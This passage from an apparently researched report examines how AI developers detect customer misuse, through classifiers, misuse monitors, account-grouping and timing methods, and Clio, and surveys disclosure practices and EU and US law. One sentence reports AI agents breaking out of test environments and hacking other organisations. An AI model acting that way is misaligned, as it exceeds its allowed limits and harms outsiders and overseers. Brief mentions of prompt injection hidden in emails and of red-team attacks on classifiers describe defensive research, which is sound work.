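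A 5% false alarm rate is far too high for most real traffic. An app that sends 500,000 requests a day would produce about 25,000 false flags daily. Anthropic has reached much lower rates with classifiers that cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

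Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both figures with a two-stage system. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second classifier, which uses more compute and makes the decision. In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity as it answers. On real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the classifiers, and none found a way to get detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final system.

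If such flags fell at random, a rate of 0.05% would give a customer one for every 2,000 exchanges, on average. A developer that suspended accounts after a single flag would eventually suspend most of its largest customers.

### Following a sequence of requests

A classifier that reads each exchange separately can miss a harmful project made up of ordinary-looking steps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitoring the whole conversation helps. They used transcripts of AI agents working for users, some of whom had divided a harmful goal into several steps. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78% of these cases, while one that also saw everything before it flagged 96%, with false alarms limited to 10% for both.

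The timing of the flags was worse. Ideally, a monitor raises its first flag after the agent begins a harmful action and before it finishes. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did this in only 33 to 50% of harmful cases. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparation that was harmless in itself. A developer that blocked users at that point would sometimes block people who had done nothing wrong.

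Most versions of these monitors also flagged 28 to 48% of transcripts in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed, but a developer deciding whether to investigate a user might still want to know about the request.

In other transcripts the user was innocent, and the harmful instruction was hidden in something the agent read, such as an email. A monitor that judged the user's apparent intent did little better than chance on these transcripts, while one that judged the agent's actions was almost always right. Suspending the user's account in such a case would punish the victim, much as it would have punished the companies whose keys Storm-2139 stole.

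A single AI model wrote all the agents' messages in these transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the monitors as ready to control real traffic. Tracking a user also requires knowing which requests are theirs, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes a stable account or identifier. When a deployer's users share one API key, the developer would need safety identifiers to tell them apart, and under zero data retention it would have no history to track.

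### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of a developer's 1,000,000 accounts are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It flags 95 harmful accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Most flags are wrong because harmful accounts are so rare that even 1% of the legitimate accounts far outnumbers them.

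A second signal can change the result. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and the developer acts only when both signals flag an account.

| What the developer requires | Harmful accounts | Honest accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, with independent errors | 76 | 200 | 28% |
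| Both signals, when the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 76 | 5,000 | 1.5% |
| Three signals, the third as good as the second and also independent | 61 | 4 | 94% |

As with Danske Bank's three lines of defence, the improvement depends on the errors being independent. Two classifiers that read the same text will often make the same mistakes, because a security consultant's questions about malware can set off both. A shared payment card or unusual timing is more likely to be independent of the words. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a classifier that reads the text because the two seemed to pick up partly different signs of an attack.

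Requiring signals to agree also means missing more harmful accounts. The first monitor alone misses five, requiring two signals to agree misses 24, and requiring three misses 39. A developer might therefore suspend accounts only when several signals agree, but still have someone review the most worrying accounts flagged by just one.

Real figures on wrongful flags are scarce. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. The rise could mean that bans became less accurate or that reviewers became more lenient. Neither percentage is a false alarm rate, because most banned users did not appeal, and some of them may have been innocent.

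### Grouping related accounts

Links between accounts can provide a second signal and reveal groups whose members all look ordinary. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how much a developer could learn from the requests alone. The method builds a topic profile from each account's requests for a week and compares it with the previous month's traffic. It then looks for accounts that deviate from normal in the same direction and checks whether the group stands out more than groups of ordinary users did in past weeks.

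Khilar, an independent researcher, planted 50 cooperating accounts in a public collection of real chats. When these accounts asked questions typical of distillation, the method caught them in 86 to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Checking one account at a time caught almost none of them.

But the planted accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in these tests. Khilar found no usable detector when they made up 2.5% or less, and 50 accounts among 100,000 customers would be only 0.05%. The method also cannot distinguish users by motive. Honest users testing a model's mathematics from three or ten accounts triggered it in about 80% of weeks.

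*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses as evidence the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. A program that spreads work over many accounts often leaves a regular pattern. For example, if it uses 40 accounts in strict rotation, the accounts are busy in turn and end up with almost equal numbers of requests.

Khilar tried this on three hours of logs from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models, after adding simulated groups. Without a lead, the search failed to find a simulated group. When it started with a fifth of a group's accounts, it ranked a typical hidden member above 94 to 100% of outsiders within 20 minutes, for four kinds of group. At 94%, about 180 of 3,000 unrelated accounts would still rank ahead of the member.

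The logs also contained real groups. In one, 46 accounts had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, nearly all to the same model. This is very strong evidence that one program was sending requests through all of them, but the program could have belonged to a reseller or to a company with a lawful reason for using several accounts. Khilar calculates that if there are ten honest set-ups of this kind for every harmful campaign, only about 9% of alarms based on timing alone will identify a harmful campaign. Khilar therefore recommends starting with an account that other evidence has exposed and using timing to find the rest of its group.

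### Clio and what followed

The methods so far look for something in particular. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read millions of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. For research, Clio drops groups with too few people or conversations.
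4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a short description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

On nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety investigations, Anthropic leaves out steps 3 and 5, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. One run found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but they came from a network producing spam. Other runs found resellers and revealed faults in Anthropic's classifiers, which had been flagging job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

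Single-exchange checks would have handled the spam network one case at a time, much as Wells Fargo handled its employees. But they can stop a dangerous answer before the user receives it. Clio works afterwards and needs many similar conversations, so it would probably miss one person asking once for help with a weapon. A developer needs both methods to catch coordinated misuse as well as isolated dangerous requests.

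Anthropic has since given outside researchers limited access to Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations in spring 2026. The researchers saw only descriptions and totals, and Anthropic passed signs of misuse to its Safeguards team.

The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to notice the mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. At Danske Bank, by contrast, the summaries that reached the bank's leaders were too reassuring. In both cases, the remedy is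 to let somebody check a sample of the originals.

Outsiders also disagree with Anthropic about how private the summaries are. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. With Claude models, they learnt the illness of 39% of invented patients, compared with 22% when they guessed from what they already knew. In a sample of 100,000 chats, they succeeded with only 2%, but every answer the attack gave was right. These tests left out the final privacy check, which the researchers examined separately and found unreliable.

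Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's published data, and they could not identify any users. Anthropic considers the kind of attack that Annamalai and colleagues describe possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know a study's question or timing in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers who take part in a study, or people close to them, might know. The two teams' results are compatible, since the Imperial specialists examined particular published data and Annamalai and colleagues tested what the system could leak under attack.

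### Privacy costs and untested traffic

Every method requires the developer to see or keep something that a customer may want to protect.

| Method | What the developer must see or keep | Closest test to real business traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | The customer's data, perhaps including medical records or trade secrets | Data sets that researchers chose |
| Testing the altered model | The model's answers, which may repeat private training data | Models that researchers fine-tuned |
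| Audits by AI agents | The data and the model | 13 models that researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's API |
| Checking single exchanges | Each exchange, but only while the model responds | Real traffic at Anthropic |
| Following a sequence | A user's earlier requests and a stable identifier | Transcripts written by AI |
| Grouping by topic | Many customers' requests over several weeks | Public chats, with each network address treated as an account |
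| Grouping by timing | Times and account codes, but no words | Three hours of traffic on a public platform |
| Clio's safety runs | Summaries that lead back to accounts | Consumer conversations and some API traffic |

Timing data reveals the least about what people write, though a record of when somebody works can also be harmful. Summaries help protect users from curious staff, but when Clio is run for safety purposes, the results stay linked to accounts, so privacy depends mainly on who has access.

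None of these tests shows what share of harmful business customers a method would catch. Anthropic's test on real traffic counted flags, so it did not measure misuse that went unflagged. The 2026 pilot of Clio left out business and API customers, and Clio's safety runs exclude some organisations with zero data retention.

Results from individual users may not apply to deployers. A homework app sends thousands of similar questions with the same instructions attached, so a method that looks for coordination could flag many legitimate questions. A developer could measure this by planting cases, as Khilar did. With a deployer's consent, testers could send known patterns of misuse through its app, and the developer could count how many its monitors caught and how many of the app's ordinary users they flagged.

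## Commercial incentives and legal duties to monitor AI customers

Planting test cases in a deployer's traffic would cost a developer money and might show that a valuable customer has many abusive users. Whether the developer wants to find out depends on what it would gain and what the law requires.

### Who bears the harm

Deployers generally pay by use, so a harmful request earns the developer as much as a harmless one, and suspending a deployer ends its payments. Monitoring can also lose the developer sales before it finds any misuse. A hospital or law firm may reject a developer that stores its requests in favor of one that promises not to. Some deployers also compete with the developer. A company that sells a coding assistant has reason to worry if the developer whose model it uses sells one too and can read its customers' requests.

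What the developer gains by acting depends largely on who bears the harm. The entries below are inferences from who pays and who suffers.

| Conduct | Who mainly bears the harm | What the developer gains by stopping it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The developer | Protection of its technical lead | Fees for the requests |
| Resale of flat-price subscriptions | The developer | An end to heavy use at a loss | Little |
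| Use of stolen keys | The keys' owners and the victims of the misuse | Customers' trust | Little |
| An unsafe consumer product | End users | Less risk of bad publicity | A paying deployer |
| Harmful use by a large customer | Outsiders | Little, unless the use becomes public | A large contract, and perhaps others |

The known cases mostly fit the expectation that companies look harder for misuse that hurts their own business than for misuse that hurts others. Anthropic and OpenAI reported distillation campaigns against their own models, and Microsoft pursued the users of stolen API keys across several countries. But it took a consumer group to expose the problems with the talking bear and a newspaper to expose the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud.

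Developers also act against paying customers whom they suspect of copying their models. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not bar sales to the subsidiaries. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. That month, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude.

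These cases suggest, but don't prove, that developers give more attention to distillation than to harm to end users. Distillation is easier to count because it involves thousands of coordinated accounts. Developers also have a political reason to publicise it, and may deal with other abuse quietly. They do spend money to prevent some harms that cost them nothing directly. For example, Anthropic accepted higher running costs for its weapons classifiers, although a catastrophe involving Claude would hurt Anthropic too. Developers are more likely to neglect ordinary harms, such as those from a scam run through a deployer's app or a carelessly built hiring tool.

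A developer could help settle the question by publishing how many business customers it acted against for each kind of violation, and whether its own monitoring or an outside complaint started each case.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders currently have to rely mainly on indices of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the scores, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The final average was about 41 out of 100.

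The table shows the share of available points that four of the companies earned on topics related to downstream use. The company Writer sells AI to businesses.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Writer | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and its enforcement | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reporting | 57% | 43% | 71% | 86% | 43% |
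| Which products and customers use the model | 29% | 29% | 14% | 86% | 29% |
| Amount and type of use | 60% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 25% |

Companies are much more open about their rules than about what customers do. The index can award a point to a company that admits it lacks some information and names who holds it, so Writer's perfect score in the last row does not mean that it sees everything. Writer and IBM both disclosed that they lack important information from deployers about how their models are used. The scoring is a fair measure of openness, but a company can score well while monitoring very little.

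OpenAI disclosed less about enforcement in the 2025 edition than in the 2024 edition. For 2024, Wan and colleagues quote a description of human reviewers, classifiers, suspensions and investigations of unusual API traffic. For 2025, they quote only a statement that the model can refuse to use its image tool if a request may break the rules. OpenAI has since published more, including its procedure for suspicious cyber activity.

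The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This is a clearer sign of declining openness than the fall in the average score for all companies from 58 to 41 in a year, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some others had become stricter.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement than on counting. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, drawing mostly on public material but also on a survey that five of the companies answered. For information sharing, three companies received grades between B- and B+, and the other six D+ or lower. The grades cover much more than customer monitoring, so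 a high one does not show that a company examines its deployers closely.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act regulates *providers* of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop models capable of many different tasks and put them on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, and publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell companies that build on a model what it can do, how to integrate it and which uses are acceptable. The FAQ lists no duty for providers to find out who these companies are or what they do.

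Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce risks to the EU, including risks from the model's use, and must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A provider would almost certainly have to examine some use to assess the risks from it, but the Act leaves considerable freedom in how to do this.

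Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that investigates little will have fewer incidents to report. This is a version of the problem that Arlen identified in corporate liability. The duty to track incidents should reduce the problem, provided the AI Office checks how thoroughly developers look for them.

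Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would take 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold.

If a fine-tuner neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. If the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

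Even a fine-tuner above the threshold only has to document its own changes and new training data. The Commission set the threshold high because it wants most companies to be free to build on existing models. But compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, since a few dozen harmful examples can undo its safety training. A fine-tuner below the threshold may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI applications. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

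The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies. A deployer's engineer who is afraid to contact the developer can therefore report to the AI Office instead, although nobody has yet published a test of these channels like the one Soltes ran on corporate hotlines.

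The first investigations may have little to do with customers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying their answers and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. The outcome would not show how the Commission would treat a developer that overlooked abuse by a deployer.

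### What American law requires

The United States has less law on the subject. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It concentrates on catastrophic risks, so a scam run through a deployer's app would not normally count as a reportable incident. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

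The federal government has nevertheless forced a developer to consider who its users are. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

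### Which company the law should regulate

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risks from modified models. Governments could regulate the companies that modify them, make the original developers manage those risks, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

Regulating fine-tuners would let authorities act directly against a dangerous modification, but it would bring thousands of companies under supervision, and small ones would find the cost hardest to bear. Regulating the original developers involves far fewer companies, many of which already say they monitor customers and restrict modifications. But it works poorly for open-weight models, and a regulator might be unable to act against the company that made the harmful change. Guidance is cheap and quick to introduce, but companies can ignore it. People who sue for damages may be unable to prove which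 company was careless, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with guidance and, if they regulate the original developers at all, require those developers to consider likely modifications. They suggest that regulators then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether fine-tuners need their own rules. Few cases of such harm had been confirmed when Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025.

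If rules for fine-tuners do prove necessary, one proposal would apply them only when the original model is already regulated and the fine-tuner either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reason to expect unacceptable risk. A warning from the original developer could be such a reason. The fine-tuner would have to register and show that the model was still safe enough. This approach targets risk more directly than the EU's compute threshold, and it makes the developer's own testing useful to the regulator. Because it covers only modifications, it would miss companies that use an unmodified model in an unsafe product.

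Rules for one company can also change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the developer of a general-purpose AI and the specialist companies that adapt it, each choosing how much to invest in safety and performance. It finds that a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialists can make the final product less safe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without regulation the developer would contribute six units of safety and the specialist three, for a total of nine. A law then requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least eight units of safety. The developer cuts its contribution to four, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist raises its contribution from three to four, and the product ends up with eight units, one fewer than it would have had without the law.

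Well-chosen standards for both companies can prevent this, because each can invest knowing the other must too. In some versions of the model, both companies also earn more. The result is purely theoretical, and one of its co-authors stresses in Fast Company Middle East that it does not measure the effect of any existing law. It still gives reason to be wary of contracts that leave all checks on end users to the deployer.

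### Checks along the whole chain

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposes regulation that would extend "Know Your Vendor" checks and disclosure of real owners to every company in the chain of resellers and business customers. It also wants export controls to follow the officers and owners of restricted companies when they move to new companies.

The proposal draws on the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. A list of forbidden companies goes out of date whenever somebody registers a new company, as the Singapore subsidiaries also showed.

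Western Union's settlement is a precedent for such checks, because it required the company's agents to disclose their subagents. But errors accumulate along a chain. If each of three companies correctly identifies its customer's owner 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Unauthorised resellers would ignore the rule, so the cost would fall on authorised resellers, which could make the grey market's low prices more attractive. The checks are therefore more likely to work against corporate groups that buy openly through subsidiaries than against hidden relays.

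### Privacy, competition and exclusion

Williams and colleagues warn that making developers responsible for downstream risks could encourage widespread surveillance, especially if developers have to store conversations for long periods to show that they complied. Most users whose conversations they stored would have done nothing wrong, and many would not know which developer's model their app was using.

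Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software do most of the reading and keeping only suspicious exchanges, but this leaves fewer records to compare later. It seems reasonable to store more where a model can do more damage, as with OpenAI's cyber models, than for a homework app.

A developer could also use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. For example, OpenAI's approval rule for gateways gives it power over businesses that may sell rival models alongside OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues add that a developer responsible for every modification might forbid modifications altogether, which would protect it from blame and strengthen its position in the market.

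Facebook's settlement partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to base enforcement only on how serious a violation is. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, publish its criteria and keep its sales staff out of the decisions. A suspended customer would still struggle to prove unfair treatment, because the developer has good reasons to keep its detection methods secret. An independent reviewer could compare suspensions confidentially and check whether the developer had treated its competitors more harshly than other customers for similar conduct.

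Another danger, seen in banking, is *de-risking*, in which a bank drops a whole group of customers because checking each one is expensive and the penalty for serving a bad one is high. Charities, money-transfer firms and small foreign banks have lost accounts this way, often without evidence against the particular customer. De-risking may also just move the risk elsewhere, as when Swedbank's Estonian subsidiary took on another bank's rejected customers.

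AI developers have already excluded whole groups. For security reasons, Anthropic's ownership rule bars companies with majority owners in China, even those that behave honestly. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, everyone lost access to them.

Cheaper checks would make developers less likely to turn away honest customers. Suppose that checking a small foreign company's owners costs $300 and that the company would bring a developer $200 in profit over the life of its account. The developer would turn away every such company, even if 99 in 100 were honest. If five developers shared the cost of one check, each would pay $60 and could afford to accept the companies that passed. An outside firm could run the check and tell the developers only whether the company had passed, so they would not have to share customer information with each other. The company would also need a way to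 correct mistakes, since one wrong result could shut it out of all five.
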